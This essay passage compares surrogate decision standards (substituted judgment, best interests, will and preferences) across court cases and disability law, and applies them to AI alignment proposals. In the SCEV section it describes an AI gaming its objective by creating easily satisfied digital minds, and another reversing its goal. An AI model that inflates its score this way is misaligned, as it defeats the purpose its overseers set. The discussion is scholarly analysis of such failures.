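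The formula doesn't explain where a competent Saikewicz would get his values. Karen Quinlan's father could draw on years of living with her. Saikewicz had spent nearly all his life in institutions and had never spoken, so the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court admitted that it might have to rely more on general criteria, such as the supposed inability of people with profound intellectual disabilities to fear death. New York's highest court later refused to guess what John Storar, another man who had never been competent, would have chosen, and some critics think such questions have no answer. The Massachusetts court had cited a reply from the law professor John Robertson, who argued that where nobody knows a person's preferences, we should go by what a reasonable person in the same situation would prefer. Even if we guessed wrong, a person who somehow became competent could agree that we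 had treated him fairly, as long as we had good reason for our guess. This defends the guess as fair treatment, which is a weaker claim than that Saikewicz would have chosen it.

The formula that counted against Saikewicz's chemotherapy could easily favour surgery for the woman with the bad hip. Suppose she can follow the surgeon's explanation for one afternoon, and knows that she'll have lost that understanding by the day of the operation. She would have to allow for weeks of severe pain with no reason or end that she could see. But she wouldn't need to understand anything to enjoy the benefit, because a hip that doesn't hurt is as good for her as for anyone else. She might gain years of comfort, while Saikewicz stood to gain some months, several weeks of them in hospital.

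### Later uses of the formula

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, in *In the Matter of Spring* (1980), used the same words for a man who had once been competent. Earle Spring was in his late seventies, with failed kidneys and severe dementia. Dialysis took five hours a day, three days a week. He kicked nurses and pulled out the needles, so the staff sedated him heavily. He had left no statement of his wishes, but his wife of fifty-five years and his son believed he would want to stop. The court held that this was enough to support the trial judge's finding that he would refuse dialysis.

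Spring had gone along with dialysis for months while he still seemed competent, which was some evidence the other way. But his doctors then hoped his mind would improve, and it had since become much worse, so his earlier consent is weak evidence of whether he would have agreed to continue. The family's opinion was probably the best evidence available, although researchers have had to measure how well relatives predict such choices.

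Massachusetts courts later applied the doctrine to sterilisation, antipsychotic drugs and artificial feeding. A probate court also used it to authorise electric shocks for Brandon, a twelve-year-old with a profound intellectual disability, autism and a seizure disorder, who lived at a residential school, the Judge Rotenberg Educational Center. He vomited and brought up food so persistently that his life was in danger. The school proposed to treat him with a device that delivers shocks of up to two seconds through electrodes on the skin. The court approved the treatment, reasoning that Brandon would have approved it himself if he were competent.

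Perhaps he would have, if nothing else could save him. But the doctrine had by now changed a great deal since Quinlan and Saikewicz, where judges used an imagined choice to protect a patient from something invasive. With Brandon, as with Jerry Strunk's kidney, they used one to supply consent for something invasive. Skinner treats substituted judgment as a legal fiction, and lawyers have long disagreed about legal fictions. William Blackstone thought them useful for repairing the inconveniences of general rules, while Jeremy Bentham called them wilful falsehoods by which judges stole the power to legislate.

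Skinner doesn't want to abandon the doctrine. He thinks Massachusetts had made it tolerable by requiring a judge to make the decision, give detailed written reasons and review any long-term treatment plan. He objects to a 1997 ruling in Brandon's case that a review need only check for a substantial change in the patient's circumstances, and needn't make the decision afresh. He cites two later reviews of students at the same school. Elly had arrived in a helmet and leg and waist restraints but no longer needed any of them, and Andrew had improved dramatically over thirteen years. In both cases the court official approved the school's plan without considering whether the student, in this new condition, would still choose it. Anyone trying to do what a being would choose has to reconsider that choice as the being changes.

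### Extrapolating every sentient being

Moret's sentientist coherent extrapolated volition (SCEV) would keep asking, and would do so for everyone at once. The AI would aim at what all the sentient beings it could affect would agree that they want, if they had much longer to think and better conditions to think in. Moret adapts the procedure from Yudkowsky's CEV:

1. The designers decide who is in. A real chance that something is sentient is enough, so the base includes humans, animals and any digital minds that might be able to suffer.
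2. The AI builds a model of each being's mind, detailed enough to predict how that mind would change if it knew more and reasoned better.
3. It makes those changes to the model. A model of a squirrel acquires knowledge and time to think, while the squirrel stays in its tree as it was.
4. The AI compares what all the altered models want and looks for preferences on which they agree.
5. It acts on those, checks who exists now, and starts again.

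The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy objects that CEV would amount to replacing humanity. He thinks present-day humans would never accept a sudden switch to the values of their extrapolated versions, so the AI would have to replace or rewire the people as well. Moret replies that the AI would only model the improved versions and consult them. They might ask it to enhance the originals, but they might equally ask it to leave the originals alone, and he finds it implausible that wiser versions of us would want us dead. He also thinks even radical enhancement could preserve a being's identity, but only if it were gradual, added abilities without destroying old ones, and left memories and many basic desires in place. An animal can't consent to each stage, so the process would at least have to leave it in control of its own life.

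Moret argues that if an AI could model a human mind in enough detail to extrapolate its volition, it could probably do the same for a squirrel's simpler mind. He doesn't think a squirrel's inability to reflect disqualifies it, because humans can't work out their own extrapolated volition without the AI's help either. And every sentient being wants something, if only to have good experiences and avoid bad ones.

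That gives the AI a starting point but little guidance on how to extrapolate from it. Part of Yudkowsky's method is to imagine people as more like the people they wish they were, and a squirrel presumably has no wish to be different. Moret admits that we have no idea what the squirrel's extrapolated preferences would be, but he thinks leaving it out would be more dangerous than including it.

### Beings who don't exist yet

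An AI powerful enough to carry out SCEV would also affect who comes into existence. Under Moret's rule, the AI should at each moment do whatever it expects will best fulfil the coherent extrapolated volition of the beings who exist then. If new beings appear as a result, the AI includes them and recalculates the volition before it acts again.

Counting everyone who will exist after the action would let the AI raise its score by creating beings that are easy to satisfy, though this rule might seem simpler and fairer. Suppose a thousand beings exist, and the AI can give each of them 60 percent of what it wants. If a fully satisfied being scores 1, the total is 600. Now the AI creates a million digital minds that want only for a certain light to stay on, and it leaves the light on, raising the total to 1,000,600. It could then neglect the original thousand completely and still score 1,000,000.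 Using the average wouldn't solve the problem, because even with the original thousand neglected, it would rise from 0.6 to about 0.999.

Under Moret's rule, the AI doesn't count the million minds when it decides whether to make them, because they don't exist yet. It makes them only if the thousand would want that on reflection. The thousand's extrapolated selves would know that newcomers get a say as soon as they exist, so they would have good reason to be careful about which minds to add.

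The rule does block this trick, but it may not stop some of the thousand from wanting newcomers who share their opinions. Whether they succeeded would depend on how the AI combined everyone's volitions, and Moret gives no detailed method for that. If existing beings want to scatter life across other planets, the rule also gives the animals that eventually evolve there no say in the launch. Moret accepts that the AI might begin such a project, but he expects it to step in once there are animals that can suffer.

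### The case from vast suffering

His main reason for preferring SCEV to CEV is the risk of outcomes with far more suffering than there has ever been on Earth. That suffering could come from the spread of wildlife and the detailed simulations already mentioned, but he also thinks an AI might create minds within its own internal programs. Suffering seems to have evolved because it helps steer animals' behaviour, and an AI that was optimising its programs might use suffering to steer them too.

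He argues that nonhuman minds would also be easier victims than humans, even if people cared about both equally. Copying a digital mind would probably take few resources compared with raising a human. Wild animals breed and die in large numbers without anybody's help. Miserable humans would try to seize control of whatever was hurting them, improve their lives, or stop having children, so somebody would have to work to keep them miserable. Humans can also usually show that they are suffering, but someone who would stop if he knew he was causing pain may carry on when the possible victim is an insect or software.

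Under SCEV, the victims' own volitions would count from the moment the victims existed, so they wouldn't have to rely on human sympathy alone. There would be an astronomical number of victims, and Moret concludes that it would become almost impossible for the AI to cause or allow such suffering.

This depends heavily on what the AI does when volitions conflict, since CEV is meant to hold back there. Suppose some humans want to stage a simulated war for entertainment, and the simulated soldiers, once running, want it to stop. Holding back might mean refusing to help with the war, or it might mean letting the humans go ahead. To be sure that the AI would intervene, Moret needs it to weigh the two sides and give more weight to the soldiers because there are more of them and they have more at stake. That is a reasonable way to settle conflicts, but it goes beyond acting on what everybody would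 agree to.

### Predators, voters and squirrels

Moret relies on the same weighing to answer the worry that extrapolated predators would give the AI violent goals. He replies that the AI would also extrapolate the prey. The wish to escape unbearable suffering is probably the strongest that any sentient being can have, so in any outcome with vast numbers of victims, their wishes would overwhelm the predators'. He doesn't claim that this rules out disaster, only that the risk is much smaller than the risk of relying on human sympathy. He adds that demanding certainty from SCEV would be unreasonable when no other proposal offers it.

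Moret's reply is a good answer to the fear that wolves would take over the future, because suffering gives the victims a strong and fairly predictable wish to avoid it. But extrapolated animals might also want strange things that would hurt nobody and still leave the world unrecognisable to the humans in it, and he has no similar assurance about those preferences.

Another objection is that SCEV is undemocratic, since most people probably wouldn't vote for an AI that gave equal consideration to animals. Moret answers with the principle of all-affected interests, an idea from democratic theory that everyone affected by a decision has a claim to have their interests represented in it. A superintelligence would affect every sentient being, so a human electorate would be too small. The principle supports giving animals some representation, but it doesn't specify how much. People who would accept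 a representative for hens might well refuse to let each hen count for as much as a person. There is also a practical problem, because only humans can vote on whether to widen the electorate.

In reply to the argument from simplicity, Moret points out that extrapolating one person would be simpler still. That is a fair moral point, but each added mind gives engineers another chance to make a mistake, and the risk of mistakes is one of Moret's reasons for caution.

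### Why trying might still be unwise

Moret argues only that SCEV would be better than CEV if we could successfully build either. He doesn't conclude that anyone should try, and one of his reservations is that a design can fail in worse ways as its goal comes closer to what matters. For example, an AI might correctly learn that digital minds count, and so create a great many of them, but misread the signs of suffering in minds unlike any it has met. An AI with no interest in digital minds would be less likely to create so many. An error might also make the AI pursue the opposite of its goal. The opposite of what every sentient being most deeply wants is about as bad as a future could be, while reversing a cruder goal might only produce a strange future.

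His other reservation, the backlash mentioned earlier, applies only when several parties have a say. A single group choosing between the two proposals could simply pick the better one.

These reservations, like Moret's main argument, rest on the claim that even a small chance of enormous suffering matters. The choice between the proposals therefore depends partly on whether human indifference or a botched attempt to include everyone is more likely to cause such suffering. Moret doesn't estimate either probability. He is right that nobody could weigh the costs and benefits without knowing how much better SCEV would be if it worked, but this is far from a recommendation to build it.

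### How far to extrapolate

Moret and the Massachusetts judges both hold that a being doesn't count for less because it can't reason, and that others shouldn't simply impose what the majority prefers. Both imagine a version of the being that can choose, and leave the real one unchanged. But the judges were deciding on one treatment for one patient, and they then weighed the choice he would have made against the state's interest in preserving life. Moret's AI would extrapolate the choices of billions of beings together and use the result to guide everything it did.

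They also differ on how to treat the being's limits. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court imagined a competent Saikewicz deciding for the real one, and it took the real man's confusion and fear as given when it weighed the treatment. Moret treats a being's inability to reason about its goals as something the extrapolation should overcome. This difference could change the decision. A Saikewicz who understood time and death might want the extra months, as most people do, and might expect to bear the pain because he knew what it was for. If an AI acted on that preference, the real Saikewicz would suffer the pain without understanding why.

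Moret could avoid this mistake. A fully informed model would know that it was a model, and that the man on the drip would understand nothing. We could ask it what should happen to him as he is, or what it would want for itself with its new abilities. The definition of SCEV doesn't specify which question the AI should ask. If a caged hen understood her situation for an hour and knew that she would then go back to being an ordinary hen, she might choose more room, somewhere to scratch and an end to the pain in her feet. If she were choosing for her extrapolated self, she might want an education. Moret is open to this, and cites several philosophers who think we have good reasons to raise animals' mental capacities to something like a human level.

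## Third view: serve the being's interests

The third view is that whoever looks after a being should try to make its life go well. Doctors and judges call this the best interests standard. A being that has never held a considered value can still feel pain, fear or comfort, so its life can go well or badly for it. For example, the pain in a caged hen's feet is bad for her, and we can know this without imagining what she would want if she were educated.

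The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock set out the standard in *Deciding for Others* (1989): the surrogate chooses the option with the greatest net benefit to the patient. In *Reconceptualizing the Experience of Surrogate Decision Making*, Braun, Naik and McCullough (2009) write that a surrogate who can confidently identify the patient's own preferences and values should follow them, and otherwise should work out how best to protect and promote the patient's interests. The woman with the bad hip has no values about surgery, so her sister would decide based on her interests. The Massachusetts judges kept to substituted judgment for Joseph Saikewicz, so they had to imagine a competent version of him who had never existed.

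The standard also makes clear that someone is deciding. Braun and colleagues describe Mr H, who had a fatal nerve disease and often told his wife that he never wanted to live on a ventilator. When he became delirious, she passed this on. Mrs F, who had lung cancer, had never discussed treatment with her husband. When doctors asked him whether to stop her breathing support, he asked them to do everything while he came to terms with her death. Braun and colleagues argue that Mr H's wife was making a report and only Mrs F's husband faced a decision, which is a much heavier burden. The disabled woman's sister, like Mrs F's husband, faces a decision. If the hospital's AI recommended surgery because the woman "would want it", it would be presenting a decision as a report.

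The philosopher Loretta Kopelman argues in *The Best-Interests Standard as Threshold, Ideal, and Standard of Reasonableness* (1997) that when people use "best interests" to make an actual decision, they are asking for a reasonable choice among the options that exist. They also use the phrase to say when outsiders may step in, as in cases of neglect, and to describe an ideal for policy. When making a decision, the surrogate should use the best information she can get and aim for the greatest benefit with the least burden. She shouldn't settle for anything that informed people of good will would find unacceptable for someone in that position. Although "best" taken literally might oblige the sister to find the finest hip surgeon in the country and sell her house to pay him, Kopelman's standard would let her choose a competent surgeon at the local hospital.

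### The English checklist

English law has turned the standard into a procedure. Section 4 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* lists what anyone deciding for a person without capacity must do. Here are most of those requirements, applied to the hip operation.

| What the decision-maker must do | For the woman with the bad hip |
|---|---|
| Avoid deciding merely on age, appearance, or a condition that invites unjustified assumptions | Nobody may assume that walking matters less to a disabled woman |
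| Consider whether the person is likely to gain capacity, and when | She isn't, so there is no point in waiting for her to decide |
| Help the person take part as fully as practicable | Staff could take her to see the ward and watch how she reacts |
| Consider her past and present wishes and feelings | Her fear of needles counts, and so does her attachment to her sister |
| Consider the beliefs, values and other factors that would probably influence her if she had capacity | There is very little to find |
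| Consult carers and others interested in her welfare, where practicable and appropriate | Her sister and the staff who know her |

The official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* explain that Parliament left "best interests" undefined because the Act covers so many kinds of decision. They describe an objective test in which no factor has priority over another, as opposed to substituted judgment. Two conscientious people could therefore go through every step for this woman and still disagree about the operation. The Act allows for this because, outside court, a decision-maker who has taken the steps complies with the section if she reasonably believes that her choice is in the person's best interests.

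The checklist differed greatly from the older idea that best interests meant whatever a responsible doctor thought best. Lady Hale (2013) traces the change in *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust (Respondent) v James (Appellant)*, the UK Supreme Court's first decision under the Act. In *Re F*, an earlier case about sterilising a woman who couldn't consent, there were suggestions that a doctor need only act in line with an accepted body of medical opinion, the test that English courts used for negligence. But accepted opinion can support both operating and not operating, and, as the Court of Appeal later pointed out, there can logically be only one best option. Deciding what is in a patient's best interests means considering the patient, including everything about her life that isn't medical, rather than whether the doctor behaved acceptably.

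### David James

David James had been a professional musician for more than fifty years. He went into hospital in May 2012, aged about 68, and caught an infection that put him on a ventilator. A stroke, a cardiac arrest and repeated organ failure followed, and by July he could no longer make decisions about his treatment. He still kissed his wife when she leaned in, smiled as he turned the pages of a newspaper, and seemed to enjoy the videos on his son's phone. The hospital asked a judge to declare that, if he got worse, doctors could lawfully withhold strong drugs for low blood pressure, a machine to do the work of his kidneys, and resuscitation if his heart stopped.

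All his doctors thought these treatments would be wrong for him. His family disagreed, because he had pulled through every infection so far and still enjoyed seeing them. An independent specialist had at first advised against continuing even his existing treatment, because he would never function as a musician again. The specialist later withdrew this, but because of it the judge gave his opinion no extra weight. In December the judge refused the declarations. James then became much worse, and the Court of Appeal granted the declarations. He died on 31 December. His widow took the case to the Supreme Court because the two courts had reasoned so differently.

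In the Court of Appeal, Sir Alan Ward had called a treatment futile unless it had a real prospect of curing or at least easing the life-threatening illness, and held that James's wishes had to give way to his medical interests. Lady Justice Arden started from his wishes, but if they were in doubt she would assume that he wanted what a reasonable person would want. Hale rejected both approaches. She held that treatment can benefit a patient even if it does nothing for the underlying disease, and that "recovery" could mean getting back to a life that James would think worthwhile. Decision-makers must consider his welfare in the widest sense, social and psychological as well as medical, and try to see the treatment as he would. His wishes need not prevail, since even patients with capacity can't always have what they want. She still thought the Court of Appeal had reached the right result, because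 James had deteriorated so far by then.

This brings best interests close to substituted judgment. The Law Commission, whose report led to the Act, had wanted the test to contain a strong element of substituted judgment. Hale gives the example that it can't be in a patient's best interests to serve him food he dislikes when there is something equally nutritious that he likes.

That example works for the woman with the bad hip, who has tastes, but much of the rest of the judgment is harder to apply to her. James's family could say what he thought made life worthwhile, because he had spent decades showing them. Her point of view includes what hurts, what frightens her and whom she wants nearby, but no opinion on whether a few bad weeks are worth several better years. Hale accepted that one can't always find out what an incapable patient wants. Whoever decides about this woman's hip will have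 to rely on some idea of what is good for her.

### Children and the harm threshold

Judges had faced the same difficulty with babies. In a 1981 case, a baby with Down's syndrome needed an operation to survive. The Court of Appeal authorised it after asking whether her life would be so awful that she should be left to die, and one judge found no evidence that it would be intolerable. In 1991 another judge adopted intolerability as the test, but his two colleagues wouldn't treat it as a fixed rule. One of them, Lord Donaldson, said courts must consider the child's future pain and quality of life, and the pain of the treatment itself. By 2005 the Court of Appeal preferred to weigh everything relevant to the child's welfare. An intolerability test makes it hard to justify letting a child die, but it doesn't help decide whether the woman should have a hip operation, because she will live either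 way.

In *Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment* (2004), the paediatrician Douglas Diekema proposed a different threshold for when the state should overrule parents who refuse treatment for a child. Parents often choose something short of the best for a child, if only because they have other children, and nobody thinks a court should correct them each time. Diekema argued that the state should step in only when a refusal puts the child at significant risk of serious harm. The danger should also be imminent, and the treatment should be necessary and of proven value, with benefits that outweigh its burdens. There should be no less intrusive way to prevent the harm. Finally, the state should be willing to intervene in all similar cases, and most parents should find the intervention reasonable.

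If the woman's sister had a parent's authority over her and refused the operation, Diekema's test might allow the refusal, even if a judge who weighed everything would choose surgery. Years of worsening pain are a serious harm, but a slow one. Allowing the refusal respects families but can leave the patient worse off. The test also only rules out plans that would cause serious harm. Several plans might avoid that, and the hospital's AI would still have to recommend one of them. The threshold is more useful for deciding when an AI should alert others to somebody else's decision. Applied to animals, it would allow a dog's owner to buy mediocre dog food, but it is hard to see how it could allow battery cages.

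Kopelman's version of the best-interests standard is closer to this view than it sounds, because she also uses it as a threshold for intervention and requires surrogates only to choose reasonably. The two views differ mainly about what a surrogate should aim for when intervention is not at issue.

### What her interests are

Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three kinds, as Derek Parfit did in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Hedonists hold that the woman's life goes well to the extent that she enjoys it and doesn't suffer. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as health, friendship and the use of her abilities, are good for her whether or not she wants or enjoys them.

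Hedonists, desire theorists and objective-list theorists agree that the pain in her hip is bad for her, because it feels bad, she wants it to stop, and it keeps her from walking. They differ a little over the operation. A hedonist compares the total suffering with surgery and without it. A desire theorist has to weigh her strong wish to get away from the needle today against wishes for relief that she will have only in later years. An objective-list theorist can count walking as a benefit in itself, in addition to any pleasure it gives her.

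Suppose her sister moves abroad, and the staff hire an actress who looks and sounds exactly like her. The woman settles beside the actress just as she used to with her sister. A hedonist would say she has lost nothing. On an objective list that includes friendship or family, she has lost one of the best things in her life. A desire theorist needs to know whether she wanted her sister in particular or only that face and voice. She behaves the same either way, so watching her with the actress won't reveal which she wanted.

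Or suppose a daily sedative would take away her fear and most of her interest in music. A hedonist would judge the drug by whether she felt better on balance. A theory that counts only frustrated desires would support giving it to her, because she would have fewer desires to frustrate. On an objective list theory, it would count against the drug if she could no longer use her abilities.

Hedonism is the easiest of the three theories to apply to a being that doesn't reflect, but it also most readily justifies sedating her. Desire theorists often try to avoid odd results by counting only informed desires. For her, that means asking what she would want if she understood, which is the second view again. Somebody has to decide what goes on an objective list. If they include advanced learning and a career, her life will count as poor however happy she is, and people who judge a life from outside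 can make other mistakes too.

A similar ambiguity arises in research on how AI models treat one another. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish trying to improve another's experiences from trying to satisfy its preferences. A model that shares resources with one that is stuck on a task might be doing either, so they measured concern for welfare without separating the two. That is reasonable when both aims lead to the same act, but in the cases of the actress and the sedative they don't. The researchers also found that Claude Opus 4.8, which generally showed the most concern, showed more when the recipient expressed more distress. That would worry anyone who wanted to rely on such concern to protect quiet beings.

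### What changes for an AI

An AI built on this view would estimate how well a being's life is going, and recommend whatever it predicted would improve it most. This changes how it reads behaviour. The formula that Jeon and colleagues use treats behaviour as choice, but an AI that estimates welfare can treat it as a symptom. Suppose it starts with even odds that the woman's hip hurts today. She groans while dressing on 80 percent of the days when it hurts and on 20 percent of the days when it doesn't. This morning she groans, and by Bayes' rule the probability that it hurts is now

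(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

She didn't choose to groan or mean anything by it, but the AI has learned something that matters to her. This is an advantage over methods that need someone to speak or choose. The AI still has to get the 80 and the 20 from somewhere, and it can't learn whether to accept hedonism from groans, however many it hears.

### What developers tell their models

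AI companies have been wary of giving their models an aim like this, even for humans. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that benefiting humanity was the company's goal, and that it didn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. It reasoned that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what was good for society, the company would be settling moral questions for everybody.

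OpenAI's instructions to its models mention the people the models affect. Its *Model Spec* (2025) included preventing serious harm to "users or others" among its aims. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganised the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. A care plan affects the woman in the hospital, so both values cover her. A company's egg order affects hens, but it is unclear whether "those affected" is meant to include them.

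In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz regrets some of the changes. OpenAI dropped a section headed "love humanity" along with its style guidance, and he objects that loving humanity isn't a matter of style. OpenAI also moved a principle about controlling side effects to a level where users can override it, though this may make little difference in practice.

In its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic distinguishes the people Claude acts for, called principals, from others whose interests Claude should give weight to. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests. Claude should also attend to users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. If the hospital is the operator and a doctor is the user, the woman is in much the same position as the other side in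 a negotiation. Claude should care about her wellbeing, but it would work for her only if the hospital told it to. The best interests standard requires more than consideration, because a surrogate's whole job is to act for the person.

### An AI aligned with animals

A company that wanted its models to serve animals' interests would have to decide how much to specify. A 2026 essay from Anima International, an animal advocacy organisation, describes a scale from broad principles to specific outcomes. Compassion and fairness are at the broad end. An instruction to reduce suffering and increase happiness in sentient minds of every kind is a little more specific. Further along, the AI maximises wellbeing under fixed assumptions, for instance that capacity for wellbeing rises in proportion to the number of neurons, and that a minute of excruciating pain is as bad as 100 hours of annoying pain.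 At the specific end, the AI replaces all animal farming with meat grown from cells and uses genetic engineering to abolish suffering in the wild.

The essay's author becomes less sure as the targets become more specific, and puts numbers on some of the beliefs an AI might ideally start with:

| Belief | Confidence |
|---|---|
| The AI should treat animals as sentient, and use the best evidence on how much they can feel | 98% |
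| It should work to reduce suffering and increase happiness in sentient minds | 85% |
| It should work to abolish the slaughter of sentient animals for food, clothing and research | 70% |
| Capacity for welfare rises more slowly than the number of neurons | 55% |
| Hens in battery cages have lives with more good in them than bad | 10% |

The fourth belief is about how capacity for welfare scales with the number of neurons. If capacity is proportional to the number of neurons raised to the power n, an animal with a hundredth of another's neurons would have a hundredth of its capacity when n is 1, a tenth when n is one half, and the same capacity when n is 0. Such estimates vary enormously. A colleague of the author's estimates that a human's capacity is between one and about 100,000 times a chicken's.

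The exchange rate between excruciating and annoying pain matters just as much, including for people. Suppose the hip operation would cause the woman a total of ten hours of excruciating pain, and without it she would have annoying pain for sixteen hours a day over eight years, which is 46,720 hours. If one minute of excruciating pain is as bad as 100 hours of annoying pain, the operation counts as 60,000 hours of annoying pain and she is better off without it. At a rate of 50 hours, the total falls to 30,000 and she should have the operation.

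Whether to fix such numbers now or leave them to a more intelligent AI depends, the author reasons, on whether all sufficiently intelligent agents would arrive at the same moral truth. If they would, tying future AIs to our present beliefs could do enormous harm. If they wouldn't, we have no reason to trust their conclusions over ours. Many clever people who believe in compassion and fairness give animals almost no weight, so the author would fix the principle that animals' interests deserve real weight, but would happily let a more intelligent AI choose the exponent. One reader objected that humans should keep deciding what AI is for, however well it reasons. The author agreed that judging values differs from solving problems with checkable answers, but expects people to get so used to deferring to AI that they stop noticing the difference.

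Putting the percentages directly into a model doesn't seem possible at present. Training could get a language model to output that it is 98 percent sure animals are sentient without making it act accordingly. The author therefore proposes training a model on many practical cases that advocates already agree about, so that it learns a policy that fits them. For example, an AI that buys food for a company should choose higher-welfare eggs if the extra cost is reasonable, and one that helps to develop drugs should avoid painful animal experiments unless avoiding them would cause considerable harm. A team the author managed had found that most current models describe animal welfare as important when asked. The models varied more in whether they identified that a request would affect animals, and most of all in whether they kept defending the animals' interests when a user pushed back. Training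 on concrete cases is a sensible way to make models act on the concern they express.

It is less clear that the method avoids the arguments about principle. Training would take so many cases that AI would have to write most of them, and somebody would have to give it rules for writing them. The author also admits that nobody knows whether a model trained to buy better eggs would give answers we could endorse about, say, ending predation. The woman in the hospital shows how this could go wrong on a small scale. Everyone agrees that she should have pain relief before a dressing change and her sister beside her afterwards. In cases like these, what comforts her now is also good for her later, so a model could learn them all perfectly and still be unable to weigh a month of pain against ten years of it.

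The author's fallback is to look for the smallest set of values that would still make the future good for animals. That might be only the principle that compassion and fairness extend to every being capable of suffering or autonomy. Companies are likely to teach their models compassion and fairness anyway, and people worried about digital minds could support the same wording. But such a broad principle leaves open how to weigh different beings' interests, so the AI would have to rely heavily on its own judgment about what is good for a hen, for example.

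### The charge of paternalism

Acting for someone's own good against her wishes is paternalism, and a best-interests standard can seem to permit it. OpenAI's new Spec, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism or worse. It says the model should instead point out what the user may have missed, help the user think, and never treat its prediction of a choice as a choice already made. This is good advice for dealing with a man about to send an angry email, but it depends on the user being able to think the choice through. The woman with the bad hip can't reach a considered decision about surgery, however much help she gets.

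People who defend best interests can say that what is usually wrong with paternalism is absent here. Overruling David James would have meant setting aside a view of a worthwhile life that he had spent decades forming. This woman has never formed such a view, so the operation can't betray her considered values, even if it is a mistake. And if her carers refused to judge what was good for her, her hip would go untreated.

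The reply works best for her and for most animals. It doesn't cover a man with dementia who wrote down his wishes while he could. An infant has no past autonomy, but she will probably have some later. This is one reason English decision-makers must ask whether a person is likely to gain capacity. The notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* explain that the decision may be able to wait until the person can make it.

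The reply also doesn't address what the woman wants now. She has no considered values, but she pulls her arm away. Under the best-interests standard, her fear and the misery of being held down count as harms of the operation, which large enough benefits can outweigh. The UN committee on disability rights thinks this gives an adult's own will too little weight, and rejects the standard for adults altogether.

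## Fourth view: follow what the being shows it wants now

On the fourth view, a representative should start from what the being shows it wants now. The woman with the bad hip turns her head towards music, finishes one drink and pushes another away, and grows restless when her sister misses a visit. A baby arches its back when it has had enough milk. Most beings who are called voiceless express wants all day, through what they approach and avoid and through their gestures, moods and habits.

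There are good reasons to read this evidence before imagining a competent version of the woman or judging what is best for her. It comes from the person who has to live through whatever her carers decide, and she keeps providing it. If they misread her today, she can pull away again tomorrow, whereas an imagined version of her who understands surgery can't show them they are wrong.

Wilcox (2020) argues in *Animals and the Agency Account of Moral Status* that every sentient being has wants and can act on them. On the theory of pleasure he favours, enjoying the taste of an apple means having a desire for that taste satisfied. If the being also believes that there are apples in the bowl, the desire gives it a reason to walk over to the bowl. Some philosophers deny that animals have beliefs, but Wilcox thinks that a simpler representation of the world could play the same role. If he is right,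 anything that can suffer can also act on purpose. But its purposes may be limited to immediate things like eating the apple, so they may not settle the hospital's decision about the next ten years.

### Will and preferences

The view has its strongest legal backing in Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. The article gives disabled people legal capacity "on an equal basis with others", so the law must recognise their decisions as it does everyone else's. Measures that affect this capacity must respect the person's "rights, will and preferences".

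The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the convention, made clear how far this goes in its *General comment No. 1* (2014). It said that governments had confused legal capacity with mental capacity. Many of them test whether a person has the mental capacity to make a decision, and take the decision away if the person doesn't. The committee objected that governments apply this test in a way that discriminates against disabled people, and that it relies on assessors being able to judge the inner workings of a mind accurately. It wanted governments to abolish substitute decision-making and support people to decide for themselves, including by recognizing unusual and non-verbal ways of communicating. Where nobody can determine what an adult wants, even after significant efforts, the committee said that the "best interpretation of will and preferences" must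 replace best interests.

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities later made its comment more sweeping by correcting one word. The original text listed three features of substitute decision-making and joined them with "and": the law removes a person's capacity, even for a single decision; someone other than the person can appoint the decision-maker; and the decision rests on the person's supposed objective best interests. The correction changed "and" to "or", so a system with any one of these features now counts as substitute decision-making. English decision-makers must consider a person's wishes and feelings, but they finally decide on best interests, so their system seems to count.

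It isn't obvious how to interpret a preference that nobody can determine. Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to 'the best interpretation of will and preferences'*, traces the phrase "best interpretation" to a submission in which a Canadian advocacy group argued only that some interpretations are always better than others, even if none is certain. We interpret each other like this every day. "Do whatever you like" means one thing from a boss who trusts you and another from a patient who has given up arguing with a nurse, and you can tell which is meant from what you know about the speaker. The woman's carers could likewise interpret her reaction to the ward using everything else they know about her.

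Skowron adds that accuracy alone doesn't make an interpretation the best one, because interpreting people changes them. If a carer offers the woman a kind of music she has never heard, she may develop a new preference. If carers keep ignoring her when she pushes a cup away, she may stop pushing. An observer who arrived later could then accurately report that she accepts whatever drink she gets. So he thinks we should judge whether people reach the right answer about her, and also use the rights in the convention to judge how they interpret her.

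Governments have resisted the committee's reading. When Canada ratified the convention in 2010, it declared that it understood Article 12 to permit substitute decisions, and reserved the right to continue them even if the article turned out not to (the UN agency WIPO reproduces the text). In its entry in *Reservations and Declarations*, Australia accepts substitute decisions and compulsory treatment only as a last resort, with safeguards. The committee has kept its position, and in 2025 it again told Canada and Finland to eliminate substitute decision-making, according to findings in International Disability Alliance's *IDA's Compilation of CRPD Committee's Concluding Observations* (2025).

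Many clinicians object too. Freeman, Kolappa and colleagues (2015), in *Reversing hard won victories in the name of human rights*, warned that the general comment threatened disabled people's rights to health, liberty and life, because it ruled out involuntary treatment regardless of the patient's condition. The World Psychiatric Association asked the committee to reconsider. In 2019 an editorial in the association's journal advised governments to ignore the convention where it would interfere with common sense. ENUSP (2019), a European network of people who have used psychiatric services, replied that this was an official call to ignore international law.

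The clinicians' objection is hard to answer in a case like delirium. A man with pneumonia pulls out his antibiotic drip because he thinks the nurses are poisoning him. If they let him, he'll probably be horrified next week. A defender of the convention can say that the best interpretation of his will includes what he wanted last month and perhaps his wish not to be poisoned, which the nurses can respect by treating him. This interpretation is sensible, but it overrides what he is plainly showing now. Donnelly (2016), in *Best Interests in the Mental Capacity Act*, wants the law to give will and preferences more weight but rejects the claim that it can or should abolish all substitute decisions.

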